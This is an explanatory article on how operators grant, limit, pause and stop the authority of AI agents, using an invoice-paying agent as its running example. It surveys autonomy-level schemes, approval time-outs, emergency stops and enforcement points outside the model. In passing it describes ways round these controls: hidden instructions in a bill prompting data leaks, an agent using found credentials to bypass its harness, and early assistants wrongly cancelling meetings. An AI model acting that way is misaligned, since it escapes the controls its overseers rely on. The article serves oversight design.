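# Operator override and graduated authority for AI systems

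## What it means for an operator to set an AI system's authority

Operator override and graduated authority let an operator change what an AI system may do while it is running, without altering its underlying model. Suppose a company's AI system checks each invoice against the purchase order and pays the supplier through the company's banking software. After it pays a forged invoice for £40,000, the finance manager wants it to stop paying large sums on its own.

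The company could retrain the model to make it less likely to accept a forged bill, but retraining takes time and specialist staff, and the model might still accept any particular one. Someone could instead add an instruction telling the model to ask before it pays more than £1,000. The instruction takes a minute to write but works only as far as the model follows it. Or someone could change the payment tool so that it rejects any payment above £1,000 that lacks a manager's approval. The tool would reject such a payment whatever the model produces, although forty forged bills for £999 each would still get through. Operator override and graduated authority work in this last way, through the tools and the software around them.

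### The basic terms

An *agent* is an AI model connected to tools, so it can act as well as answer. The *harness* is ordinary software between the model and the tools that passes on the model's requests and can refuse them. A model's request to pay a supplier, for example, is only text. No money moves until the harness passes that text to the banking software and the software acts on it, so the request can be checked first.

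The *operator* is a person who is responsible for the running system and is allowed to change what it can do. Here, that is the finance manager. The operator need not be the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a user as whoever issues the initial request, whether a human or another AI system. A clerk who asks the agent to process this week's bills is a user but may well have no right to raise the payment limit.

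An agent's *authority* covers which actions it may currently take, on what, and within which limits. Its *autonomy* is how far it may use that authority without a person's decision. Either can change without the other. If the manager raises the limit to £5,000 but still approves every payment, the agent gains authority but no autonomy. If she then stops requiring her approval for bills under £200, only its autonomy increases. Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to carry out an intended action. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator has little agency but may run all day in the background without supervision. Another agent with many tools may stop to ask for feedback, and so have more agency but less autonomy.

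*Graduated authority* is authority that an operator can raise or lower in steps, rather than only grant in full or remove entirely. An *override* is the operator's act of blocking, reversing, pausing, stopping or taking over what the agent is doing.

### Capability and permission

A system's capability is what it can do, and its permission is what it is allowed to do. Employers routinely separate the two. For example, an accountant who is able to judge a million-pound payment still needs a second signature to approve it. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison with human staff and use it as the basis of a review procedure for ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work.

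The procedure uses two five-step scales. The capability scale runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that can run a whole operation for long periods. The autonomy scale sets what the system is allowed to do. At A1, the agent carries out small tasks on a person's command. At A2, it advises and people act. At A3, it acts under supervision, with approvals, a way to restore the previous state or some other safeguard. At A4, it pursues a goal within fixed constraints, without approval for each step. At A5, it makes operational decisions under policies that people wrote beforehand. Reviewers assess capability first, and the result limits the autonomy level they can grant. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether anyone could undo the action and who would be accountable for a failure. A system too risky even for A1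 goes back for redesign.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company runs one step below the cap. One repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. Asked to "find and fix data gaps", it can locate a gap, diagnose the cause from the logs and start a repair job, which puts it at C4. The company holds it at A3 because an unchecked repair job can corrupt downstream data. The other system helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but only gives advice, at A2, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

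The company can also move the data-repair system between A3 and A2 as conditions change. Its capability stays the same, so nobody has to reassess it, which is the practical advantage of keeping the scales separate. It is harder to tell whether separating them makes the systems safer, because Zheng and colleagues give no error rates or incident counts for either setting. Their cases show that a large company can run agents below their capability, and why it might want to.

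The cap is open to argument. Under it, a C1 system can never rise above A1, yet a household thermostat has almost no capability and runs unattended for years. Feng and colleagues accept that a less capable agent can work autonomously if its task is simple and well defined. Zheng and colleagues also allow in their text that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with their table. The thermostat's autonomy is tolerable because its authority is limited to switching one boiler on and off.

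### From undersea vehicles to software agents

Engineers were dividing decisions between people and computers long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, particularly *supervisory control*, in which a person gives occasional orders, watches, and steps in when necessary, while a computer is in control the rest of the time. Their report introduced a ten-level scale of automation that runs from the person doing the whole job to the computer doing it. At some levels in between, the computer acts if the person approves, or announces what it will do in time for the person to stop it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, starts its history of autonomy levels with this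 scale and cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such scales can anchor regulation.

A system can be highly automated in one respect and barely automated in another, so a single number cannot describe its level of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore distinguishes four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The invoice agent, for example, might read and match bills on its own and propose payments, but leave the paying to a clerk. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A clerk who used to pay bills and now checks proposed payments has a different job, and may be better or worse at it.

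These scales describe how much a machine does, which designers usually settled in advance. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998) instead describes systems that can move between many levels of autonomy while they run, an ability it calls *adjustable autonomy*. The setting is a crewed Mars base. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to reach Earth and return, too long for anyone on Earth to steer a rover over great distances, and the crew would have little time for driving. The rover would therefore cross dull terrain by itself, and a crew member would take the controls where the ground was dangerous or interesting. The crew member could also take over just the camera while the rover continued its mission.

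For Dorais and colleagues, a level of autonomy could refer to how complex a command the machine can execute, how many of its subsystems run by themselves, how long it operates alone, or when it overrides manual control. In the last case, the machine overrides the operator rather than the reverse. The rover's software would block a human command that would drain its batteries or tip it over. They also left open who adjusts the level, which could be a person, another system or the machine itself.

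Research on software agents explored letting the machine adjust its own autonomy. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes a trial on the researchers' own group at the University of Southern California. Each member had a software assistant called Friday that could reschedule meetings, order meals and offer its user as a speaker. The first version learned from past choices when to ask and when to act. If it asked and got no reply within five minutes, it acted anyway. One assistant wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director. Another cancelled the weekly research meeting after a time-out, and a third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

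The researchers replaced the fixed rule with a calculation over whole sequences of steps. In their notation, H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide", and a D in the sequence means "postpone the meeting to buy time". In the simplest case, the value of a decision at time *t* is

*EQ*(*t*) − *W*(*t*),

where *EQ* is the expected quality of the decision, which depends on who makes it, and *W* is the cost of having kept everyone waiting until then. Postponing lowers the later waiting cost for a fixed price. The program averaged over the times at which the user might reply and chose the sequence with the highest expected value. Scerri and colleagues judged its decisions consistently sensible over several months of round-the-clock use. Even so, some users wanted to be sure that certain decisions would come to them, and the researchers added constraints with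 which a user could forbid an action or require it, whatever the calculation favoured. Those constraints come closer to present-day operator controls than the calculation does, because a person sets them and the agent's estimate of its own competence cannot remove them.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues applied the idea of levels to agents built on language models. They name each level after the role it leaves to the user. They treat autonomy as a design decision, so a developer could use the same model and tools to build an agent that works at any of the five levels. The table applies their roles to the invoice agent.

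| User's role | What the person can do | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (level 1) | Plan the work, call on the agent for help, approve or ignore its suggestions | A clerk opens a bill and asks the agent to find the matching order |
| Collaborator (level 2) | Edit the plan and the agent's work, divide tasks, take over at any point | The clerk handles disputed bills while the agent matches the rest |
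| Consultant (level 3) | Offer expertise and preferences, pause the agent, request changes | The agent works through the week's bills and asks how to treat an unfamiliar supplier |
| Approver (level 4) | Approve or reject consequential actions, supply passwords, choose in advance which actions need approval | The agent pays small bills and holds those above £1,000 for a signature |
| Observer (level 5) | Read the activity log and use an emergency off switch | The agent pays every bill that it matches to an order |

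In this table, "operator" means only a user who directs the work at the lowest level of autonomy. The finance manager, who is responsible for the system and may change its limits, is still its operator in the wider sense at every level.

The scheme also ties how often the agent turns to a person to what that person can do uninvited, though a harness could provide the two separately. A collaborator can take over the work at any moment. A consultant may have no way to do so and has to send messages or pause the agent, and an observer can only shut everything down. Feng and colleagues' fifth level therefore excludes, by definition, an invoice agent that runs for a month without asking anybody anything while the manager keeps the power to lower its limit or suspend one supplier.

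*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has already used these levels, cataloguing 30 widely used agents and making level 2 the minimum for inclusion. Measuring an agent's level is less straightforward. Feng and colleagues propose giving an agent a set of tasks with no help, then adding human involvement round by round until it reaches a chosen score. An agent that must wait for approvals would stall when left alone, and would rightly receive a lower level. However, a weak agent with no approval step would also receive a lower level because it needs help to pass, even though nothing stops it from paying bills unaided. The result therefore still depends partly on capability. This problem is common. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

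### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers, lawyers and military planners often use a smaller set of terms. With a human *in the loop*, the system acts only after a person approves the action. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With humans *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect.

The phrases fit single actions better than whole systems. The invoice agent may read bills with nobody in the loop, make small payments while a clerk watches, and hold large ones for the manager. Someone has to decide how much oversight each action gets, and often nobody does so explicitly. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, observe that people who hand long tasks to agents specify the result they want far more clearly than the authority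 they are giving. A user may authorise an agent to gather information and assume, without saying so, that she will make the important decisions herself. In their example, a personal assistant with access to a calendar might reasonably move a routine appointment on its own but should ask before it cancels an important meeting.

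## Controls that narrow, widen or suspend authority

Suppose a company's finance director limits an invoice agent to €2,000 per payment and €20,000 per day. The finance manager who runs the agent cannot change these limits. They are the agent's *authority ceiling*, the most that anyone below the director can let it do. Because the agent is new, the manager has set lower limits for now of €500 per payment and €5,000 per day.

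The agent's *effective authority* is what it may do at this moment, after the ceiling, the company's policies and the manager's current settings have all taken effect. For a limit on money, it is the smallest figure that applies:

*effective limit* = min(*ceiling*, *policy limit*, *current setting*).

When more than one party sets a list, such as the suppliers the agent may pay, only entries on every list count. If the purchasing department suspends a supplier, the agent cannot pay that supplier even though the manager's list still includes it.

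The table follows the agent's limits through two weeks.

| Day | What someone asks for | Result | Effective limits (payment / day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Nothing | | €500 / €5,000 |
| Tuesday | A clerk sees two bills with the same number and cuts the limits to €100 and €1,000 | Takes effect at once | €100 / €1,000 |
| Wednesday | The duplicate was a supplier's typing error, and the manager restores the old limits | Accepted | €500 / €5,000 |
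| Thursday | The head clerk asks for €1,500 and €12,000 until next Friday, to clear the quarter's bills | The manager checks the agent's record and approves | €1,500 / €12,000 |
| Friday | The manager asks for €2,500 a payment, to cover one large bill | Refused, because it is above the ceiling | €1,500 / €12,000 |
| Next Friday | Nothing | The temporary increase expires | €500 / €5,000 |

When the clerk set the new daily limit of €1,000 on Tuesday, the agent had already paid out €1,400. The new limit did not recover that money, but it blocked every further payment until midnight. Friday's refusal left the limit at €1,500 rather than raising it to €2,000, the nearest permitted figure, because nobody had asked for that amount. The company can still pay the large bill, but a person has to do it.

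*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a control layer for robots run by AI models. The layer combines a profile of the environment, the organisation's policy and the current settings for human authority to produce the rules in force. A robot might therefore work under loose rules in simulation and strict ones in a room with people in it, with no change to the model. The design assumes that the rules never contradict one another, so it does not need a way to resolve conflicts between them.

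In contrast, HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a guide to configuring agents on the company's industrial data platform, gives priority to the most specific setting. A setting for one action overrides a setting for a stage of the work, which overrides the default for the whole agent. This is convenient for an engineer who needs a single exception, but the exception can be looser than the default, so a strict default does not cap the agent's authority. A cap requires a rule like the minimum above, under which a more specific setting cannot add authority.

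### Permissions for each kind of action

An agent that reads every bill need not be able to pay any of them. The Security Autonomy Matrix is a planning table by the security specialist Lenny Zeltser, which the cybersecurity training organisation SANS has published. It sorts an agent's actions into five classes (read, write, send, spend and delete) because mistakes in them have different costs. Each class gets its own level of autonomy. At *Manual*, a person does the work. At *Advisory*, the AI recommends and a person acts. At *Supervised*, the AI acts once a person has approved the action. At *Conditional*, it acts alone within set limits and a person handles exceptions, and at *Independent* a person only audits afterwards. The manager might fill in the table like this:

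| Class | The invoice agent's action | What a mistake can do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Open bills and purchase orders | Expose prices or bank details | Independent |
| Write | Mark a bill as matched to an order | Distort the accounts until someone corrects it | Conditional |
| Send | Email a supplier about a missing order number | Give the wrong person information that nobody can recall | Supervised |
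| Spend | Pay a bill | Lose money before anyone notices | Conditional, up to €500 and €5,000 |
| Delete | Remove a duplicate bill | Destroy a record for good | Advisory |

In the matrix, an action is a write if the agent could undo every part of it in the same system, with the permissions it already has. If recovery depends on a saved copy, the action is a delete. Marking a duplicate bill as void is a write. Purging it is a delete even if the company keeps backups, because the backup may be missing when it is needed. An operator can use this distinction to give an agent more freedom at little risk. Zeltser's example is an agent that removes fraudulent emails from staff mailboxes. If it moves them to a quarantine folder, an administrator can restore any message it took by mistake, so the agent can handle routine cases alone.

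Sometimes the useful division runs through the middle of a class. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that help to run computer networks and cloud services, define a level of autonomy *k* as

*A*ₖ = (*T*ₖ^read, *T*ₖ^write, *G*ₖ),

where the first two terms are the tools with which the agent may look at things and change them, and *G*ₖ is the set of checks that it cannot bypass. They then separate proposing a change from executing it. An agent may draft a new network configuration and have no means of applying it.

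Few of the agents that researchers have evaluated for running online services could change anything. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systems that use language models for this work and classified each by what it did in its evaluation. Fourteen only advised, six could also gather evidence with read-only tools, and two could make changes within a restricted set of tools or transactions. Neither of those two came with a controlled comparison of outcomes in live operation. Companies may well run agents with more authority than those researchers have written up, but the published evidence for write access is thin.

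Sorting actions by class also doesn't account for their combined effects. Reading the supplier file and sending a routine email are each harmless alone. But an agent that may do both unsupervised can email the supplier file to a stranger, and an attacker who hides instructions in a bill might get it to do so. This is partly why sending stays at Supervised in the manager's table.

### Limits on amount, rate and scope

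Forty forged bills for €499 each would all pass the €500 payment limit and cost the company €19,960. The daily limit of €5,000 cuts this to €4,990 on the first day, because the payment tool refuses the eleventh bill. If nobody looks into the refusals, the agent can pay ten more bills each day and finish all forty on the fourth day. The daily limit slows the loss, but a person has to see the refusals and act on them to stop it.

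The manager can choose the daily limit by estimating the most the company could lose, which is roughly the limit multiplied by the number of days a fraud could run unnoticed. If someone reconciles the accounts every five working days, the current limit puts €25,000 at risk, and the ceiling would put €100,000 at risk. Checking the accounts more often reduces the exposure as effectively as lowering the limit, and delays fewer genuine bills.

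Limits on scope restrict where the money can go. The agent might be allowed to pay only suppliers that the company has paid before, and only into the bank account already on file. This rule would stop all forty forgeries, whatever their amounts, if they came from an invented supplier. It would not stop a real supplier from billing twice, so the limits on amount are still needed.

The effectiveness of a spending limit also depends on how payments are counted. If a €5,000 daily limit resets at midnight, the agent can spend €5,000 just before midnight and another €5,000 just after. Counting the total over the past 24 hours prevents this. Simultaneous payments can also exceed the limit. With €4,700 already spent, two bills for €300 may each pass the check, and the agent ends the day at €5,300. To prevent this, the payment tool has to reserve the money when it accepts a payment, before the bank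 confirms it.

In the design by Qin and colleagues, a check can allow an action, deny it, escalate it to a person or *modify* it, which means reducing it until it complies with the limit. Modification works well for machines, since a robot arm can pick up the same cup with less force and at a lower speed. But partial payments cause problems. An agent that pays €500 of a €900 bill stays within its limit but angers the supplier and muddles the company's accounts.

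### Approval gates and what happens when nobody answers

An approval gate holds an action until a person or an automated reviewer decides on it. Suppose the invoice agent tries to pay €420 to a supplier the company has never used. The amount is within the agent's limit, but the manager requires a clerk to review every first payment to a supplier. The harness stores the request and shows the clerk the bill, the order and the bank account. If she approves, the harness releases that payment, to that account, for that amount. If the agent changes any of these details afterwards, it needs a new approval, so that consent to one payment can't be used for another.

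Approval in advance is one of five ways a person can exercise authority in the framework by Qin and colleagues. The table shows how each one applies to the invoice agent.

| Authority mode | When the person acts | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-required | Before every action | A clerk confirms each payment |
| Approval-on-escalation | Before high-risk actions only | A clerk confirms first payments to new suppliers |
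| Interrupt-enabled | At any time during the work | The manager can pause or stop the payment run |
| Takeover-enabled | At any time, by assuming direct control | A clerk can pay the remaining bills herself |
| Review-only | Afterwards | An auditor reads the payment log on Monday |

The modes can be used together rather than as successive levels. A manager who wants confirmation of first payments will usually also want a pause button, and an auditor may read the log whichever other modes are in use.

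Every approval gate needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. In HiveMQ, after a set time the agent can *continue* as if a person had approved, *skip* the action for this round, or *reject* it. The default is to continue after five minutes, so if the clerk were at lunch, the agent would treat the new supplier as approved. One of Scerri and colleagues' office assistants followed the same rule, also with a five-minute wait, when it cancelled a research meeting.

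HiveMQ also has a stricter setting that requires explicit approval for high-impact actions. It recommends that operators set these actions to be rejected on time-out. Operators would do well to check this, because the fallback settings that HiveMQ documents apply to all actions and end in "continue".

Rejecting an unanswered request is not always the cautious choice, however. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent finds that a product has failed its quality checks and asks for permission to stop the production line. If nobody replies within ten minutes, the agent rejects its own request and the line keeps running. That may be right where a stoppage costs more than a batch of faulty goods, but if the fault could injure someone, the line should stop by default. Whoever sets the rule has to consider whether acting or failing to act would be worse.

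HiveMQ warns that a constant stream of requests can reduce the attention each one gets, and that requests can pile up if the time-out is longer than the agent's working cycle. It suggests sending requests only under certain conditions, such as when the model's stated confidence falls below 85%. This reduces the number of requests, but a model can be confident and wrong, for example when a forged bill looks genuine. For payments, it is safer to use a condition that the agent's own estimate cannot affect, such as whether the supplier is new.

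### Pausing, and taking over

A pause prevents the agent from starting anything new and keeps its place in the work so that it can resume later. Qin and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that fetches an object from a room it shares with people. The control layer has already reduced the robot's grip and speed. When a monitor detects someone entering the area around the robot, it pauses the robot and calls for human supervision, and the robot resumes once the person leaves. If the object begins to slip, a separate routine repositions it, because freezing might cause the robot to drop it.

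Here a monitor triggers the pause, so the pause is only as reliable as the monitor. In simulated trials, the monitors detected 61.3% of the violations that occurred while an action was under way. That figure mostly reflects the researchers' assumption that the monitors had an average sensitivity of 60%, but it still shows how many violations this kind of control can miss when detection is mediocre.

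Pausing the invoice agent is easier because it can stop between payments, but resuming it is difficult. During the pause, a clerk may have paid some of the waiting bills by hand, the purchasing department may have suspended a supplier, and the manager may have lowered the limit. If the agent continues from its old list, it will pay again any bills the clerk has already paid. The harness should recheck every waiting payment against the current rules, including payments that a clerk approved before the pause.

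In a takeover, a person does the work directly. The agent must lose its access to that work at the same moment, or the two may pay the same bill twice. A takeover can be partial, as with the Mars crew member who would steer the rover's camera while the rover drove on. A clerk might take over one supplier's disputed bills and leave the rest to the agent. She needs a record of what the agent has already paid, what it has promised the supplier by email, and which payments the bank is still processing.

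### Handing over to a simpler controller

A person may not be there to take over, or may not act fast enough. Engineers who build aircraft and robots can instead use the *Simplex architecture*, in which a complex controller runs for as long as a simple, trusted one could still bring the system back to safety. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting a list. A fast program that nobody has been able to prove correct runs first, with bubble sort, which is slow but proven, as the backup. A wrapper lets the fast program rearrange items but never add, remove or alter them. The wrapper then checks that the result is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the final result is always correct, however faulty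 the fast program is.

Nobody can check the steering of an aircraft in that way, because it is often impossible to tell whether a single command is right. Sha's solution is to check whether the trusted controller could still steady the aircraft after the command. If it could not, the system rejects the command. Otherwise the system allows it, even though it may be wrong. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight software is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft. Its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

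Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, built such a system for a small robot that delivers parcels along a pavement about two metres wide. A controller trained by trial and error steers it. The backup is a standard path-following method. Before each command takes effect, a decision module predicts where the robot will be one step later. It chooses the controller by this rule:

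- the trained controller, if *x*′ ∈ *X* and *t* ≥ *t*₀ + *T*;
- the backup, otherwise.

Here *x*′ is the predicted state, and *X* is the set of states from which the backup can bring the robot back to its path without breaking a safety requirement, in this case staying within one metre of the path. The last switch to the backup happened at time *t*₀, and the backup must then stay in control for at least the *dwell time*, *T*. Without a dwell time, control could flip back and forth between the two controllers, which can make the robot unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. In simulation the robot kept to its safety limits and performed about as well as established methods, and preliminary field tests supported this.

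How well this works depends on how accurately the designers know *X*. The backup takes over too late if they draw it too wide, while drawing it too narrow leaves the backup in control most of the time, so there was little point in training the other controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise finds that the architecture's success depends on a switching rule that is safe but not too cautious.

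The backup can be very crude. The automatic system that keeps some military jets from hitting the ground uses a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft level and pulling up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), which describes this system, reports that engineers disagree about how much verification a backup needs. Some focus verification mainly on the backup and the switch, so that the complex controller needs less. Others don't assume that the backup is verified at all.

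An invoice agent can use part of this. Its backup could be a short program that pays a bill only if it matches an order to the cent and goes to an account the company has paid before. Everything else waits for a clerk. The harness might switch to the backup after three refused payments in an hour and keep it in charge for at least a working day. But the invoice agent has no equivalent of *X*. A robot that drifts can steer back, but no backup can recover money from a forger's account, so the check has to come before the payment. Sha also requires that faults in the complex part can never corrupt the simple part. If the agent can edit the list of known bank accounts, it can add a forger's account, and the backup will then pay the forger too.

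### The full stop

After a pause, operators expect the work to resume, whereas a full stop ends the work and restarting takes a fresh decision. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the international standard for emergency stops on industrial machines, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function, but without disabling protections such as the release of a trapped person. Once someone triggers it, the stop must hold until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command may have any effect on the stopped operations before then.

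The standard adds that the reset "shall not initiate machine start up". Resetting the button confirms that the emergency is over, but people may not yet be ready for the machine to move. If the reset also started the machine, a technician who had just freed a colleague's sleeve could injure her by resetting the button.

Software can easily break this rule. Many companies run their programs under a supervisor that restarts anything that crashes, and many payment systems retry a failed payment until it goes through. If the manager stops the invoice agent by killing its process, the supervisor may restart it within seconds. If she blocks its payments for an hour, forty retries may be waiting when she lifts the block. A stop that followed the machinery rule would block payments at the payment tool, outside the agent. Clearing the stop would not release any payments. Someone would still have to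 start the agent and decide which waiting payments should go ahead.

ISO 13850 also requires that the person at the button not have to weigh the consequences before pressing it. People hesitate if a stop might wreck the machine, and someone can lose a hand during the delay. Designers can meet this requirement by choosing how the machine stops. In ISO's terms, a category 0 stop cuts the power at once, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power. For the invoice agent, category 0 would mean cancelling its banking password immediately, perhaps in the middle of a batch. Category 1 would let the agent finish and record the current payment before the password is cancelled. Category 1 leaves the accounts in better order and costs at most one more payment of €500, so it is the better choice unless someone has stolen the password.

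Each button also has a *span of control*, the part of the machinery it stops, and people must be able to tell what that part is. A company with six finance agents needs to decide whether the red button on the manager's screen stops one of them or all six, and label it accordingly.

The standard applies to machines with moving parts and does not oblige software companies to follow it. Under it, an emergency stop may supplement other safeguards but must never replace them. A manager who leaves an agent's limits at their maximum because she can always stop it is relying on noticing the problem in time.

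### Why widening takes longer than narrowing

On Tuesday a clerk cut the agent's limits by herself, in seconds, on a suspicion that proved false. Only the manager could restore them, and Thursday's increase required a request, a look at the record and an end date. Limits are deliberately easier to cut than to raise. A needless cut delays some bills, but people soon complain and the manager can reverse it. A mistaken increase may go unnoticed for weeks and lose money that can't be recovered. It therefore makes sense to let many people narrow an agent's authority but only a few widen it.

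The Security Autonomy Matrix turns the second half of this into a procedure. Each workflow has a row that names the person who answers for the agent's actions, and only that person may grant more autonomy. The row also records the point at which a person approves, overrides or reverses an action, the harm that could still occur, and the events that would reopen the decision. SANS gives the example of an email agent that removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. After the row's expiry date, any action that the agent was taking alone needs a person's approval again until the accountable person renews the grant. The invoice company's rule was less strict and returned the limits to their earlier level. Under both rules, an agent cannot keep a temporary increase in authority just because nobody remembered to remove it.

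Under the matrix, an agent has to earn authority. It might start at Supervised and move up when its record supports the change. A significant change to the underlying model reopens the decision, since the agent earned its record with the old one. A later section covers formulas for these promotions and demotions. Even a spotless record can mislead. Three months of correct payments under €500 are good evidence that an agent can handle bills of that size, but it has never had to judge a bill for €1,500, and forgers may prefer larger bills. The manager could let the agent propose larger payments for a month, with a clerk approving each one, to gather the missing evidence before the company takes the risk.

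Narrowing an agent's authority can also do harm. If the agent isolates infected computers, cutting its authority during an attack helps the attacker. If it handles wages, stopping it just before payday delays everyone's pay. A careless or resentful colleague can also misuse a control that is open to anyone. Logging who narrowed what, and when, reduces this risk without slowing the control much. When an agent's inaction would be dangerous, the company needs a substitute ready before it makes the agent easy to stop.

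The matrix is a practitioner's framework based on established practices, such as setting expiry dates for exceptions to security policy and gradually giving junior doctors more independence. Zeltser offers no data on whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

### The case against levels

Several of these controls rely on levels of autonomy, which some experts on human-machine work think are a mistake. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and judged them "counter-productive" because they focused on the computer rather than on how it and its operator worked together. The studies also implied that a vehicle could work at one level for a whole mission. In a briefing on the report, the board advised the department to abandon efforts to define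 levels. It wanted designers to decide explicitly which tasks fall to the person and which to the computer, and to let that division change with the phase of the mission.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) took the argument further in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. The paper argues that autonomy mixes up at least two things: *self-sufficiency*, how well a machine can manage without help, and *self-directedness*, how free it is from outside control. A machine can be high on one and low on the other, so it has no single place on a scale. People under-use a capable machine when they give it little freedom. The paper's example is the early Mars rovers, which a large team on Earth directed in detail because a failure would have been so expensive. Giving an incapable machine a lot of freedom means trusting it too much. The paper adds that levels are not always in a clear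 order, that they encourage designers to picture work as a sequence when much of it happens at once, and that they leave out teamwork.

Setting levels separately for each action answers much of this. The invoice agent has no overall level, and the manager can change its level for emails at the end of the quarter without changing the others. This is close to the explicit division of tasks that the Defense Science Board asked for. The order of levels within one action is also fairly clear, because it depends on whether a person decides before the action, only in exceptional cases, or afterwards. A level records a decision about how much freedom to give the machine, not how intelligent the machine is, and Feng and colleagues treat autonomy the same way.

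Bradshaw and colleagues' point about teamwork still holds. They argue that people can work with a capable machine only if they can see what it is doing, understand why, and predict what it will do next. A table of permissions records who decides, but not what that person will know at the time. For example, two companies could both put first payments to new suppliers at Supervised, yet the clerk at one sees the bill, the order, the supplier's registration and the agent's reason for thinking that they match, while the clerk at the other sees only "Pay €420?" and two buttons.

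## Keeping the controls separate from the model

When a clerk presses "No" on a proposed payment, her answer has an effect only if something prevents the agent from paying. Limits, pauses and stops also need something to enforce them. Each of these controls has to take effect somewhere between the model and the bank, and where it does so determines who can change it, how quickly, and whether the agent can get round it.

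### Where a limit can live

A company has five places to put the rule that its invoice agent may not pay more than €500 without approval. The model's developer could train the rule into the *weights*, the numbers inside the model that produce its behaviour. Someone could write it into the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with every task. An administrator could set it in the harness, or attach it to the agent's *credentials*, the passwords and keys it uses to log in to other systems. Or the company could ask its bank to enforce the limit on the account. The bank's software is the *target system*, where the action takes effect.

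| Where the limit lives | Who can change it | Whether the agent can alter it or argue with it | How soon a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's developer | Persuasive text can lead the model to act against its training | After retraining, often weeks or months |
| System prompt | Whoever configures the agent | Other text that the model reads competes with it | From the next task or message |
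| Harness settings | An administrator | Argument has no effect, but an agent with access to the settings file can edit it | At the next request, if the harness rereads its settings |
| Credentials | Whoever issues them, such as the bank or the IT department | Argument has no effect, but the agent can use any other credentials it finds | At once if the target checks every use with the issuer, otherwise when they expire |
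| Target system | Its owner, here the bank | Neither, unless the agent has an administrator's rights there | At the next transaction |

A model's weights and prompts influence which actions it proposes, but they cannot block an action once the model proposes it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore argues that neither can serve as an *enforcement point*, a place outside the model where software checks an action and can refuse it. The paper accepts that training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions. But nobody can verify that a trained model will comply whatever hostile input it receives, and training leaves no record of individual decisions for an auditor to inspect. Developers acknowledge some of these limits. For example, *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, but Anthropic warns that training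 is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document.

*Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that answers each request from the model with allow, deny or "ask a person". It first refuses anything on a list of actions that are never safe, then anything that would change data while the agent is in read-only mode, then anything that a rule for the current run forbids. It consults the surrounding application's rules only after these checks, so a permissive rule there cannot reverse an earlier refusal, whereas an exception in HiveMQ's settings can. The harness can also hide a tool from the model, which reduces the number of attempts to use it, but the check on each request is still what enforces the limits.

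However, a harness checks only the requests that pass through it. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture for programmers, points out that when a program calls an outside service directly, the harness's permission rules are never applied to the call. If the invoice agent can write and run a script, and the script can find the bank password, the script can pay a bill without using the payment tool. A limit at the bank would still apply, but the bank receives only an amount and an account number, so it cannot check whether the goods arrived. Limits closer to the target cover more of the routes to it but can use less information about the action, so a company that cares about its €500 limit has good reason to set it in more than one place.

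### One payment, from request to log

Suppose the model produces a request to pay €380 to a regular supplier. The enforcement point in the payment tool holds the request and queries a separate program, the *policy decision point*, to determine whether it may go ahead. That program looks up the agent's effective authority and any conditions on this payment, such as a clerk's approval.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) allows the answer *hold* as well as *permit*, *deny* and *escalate*. *Hold* means that a condition is still outstanding. The enforcement point sends the payment to the bank only after a *permit*, then records the request, the answer and the outcome in a log.

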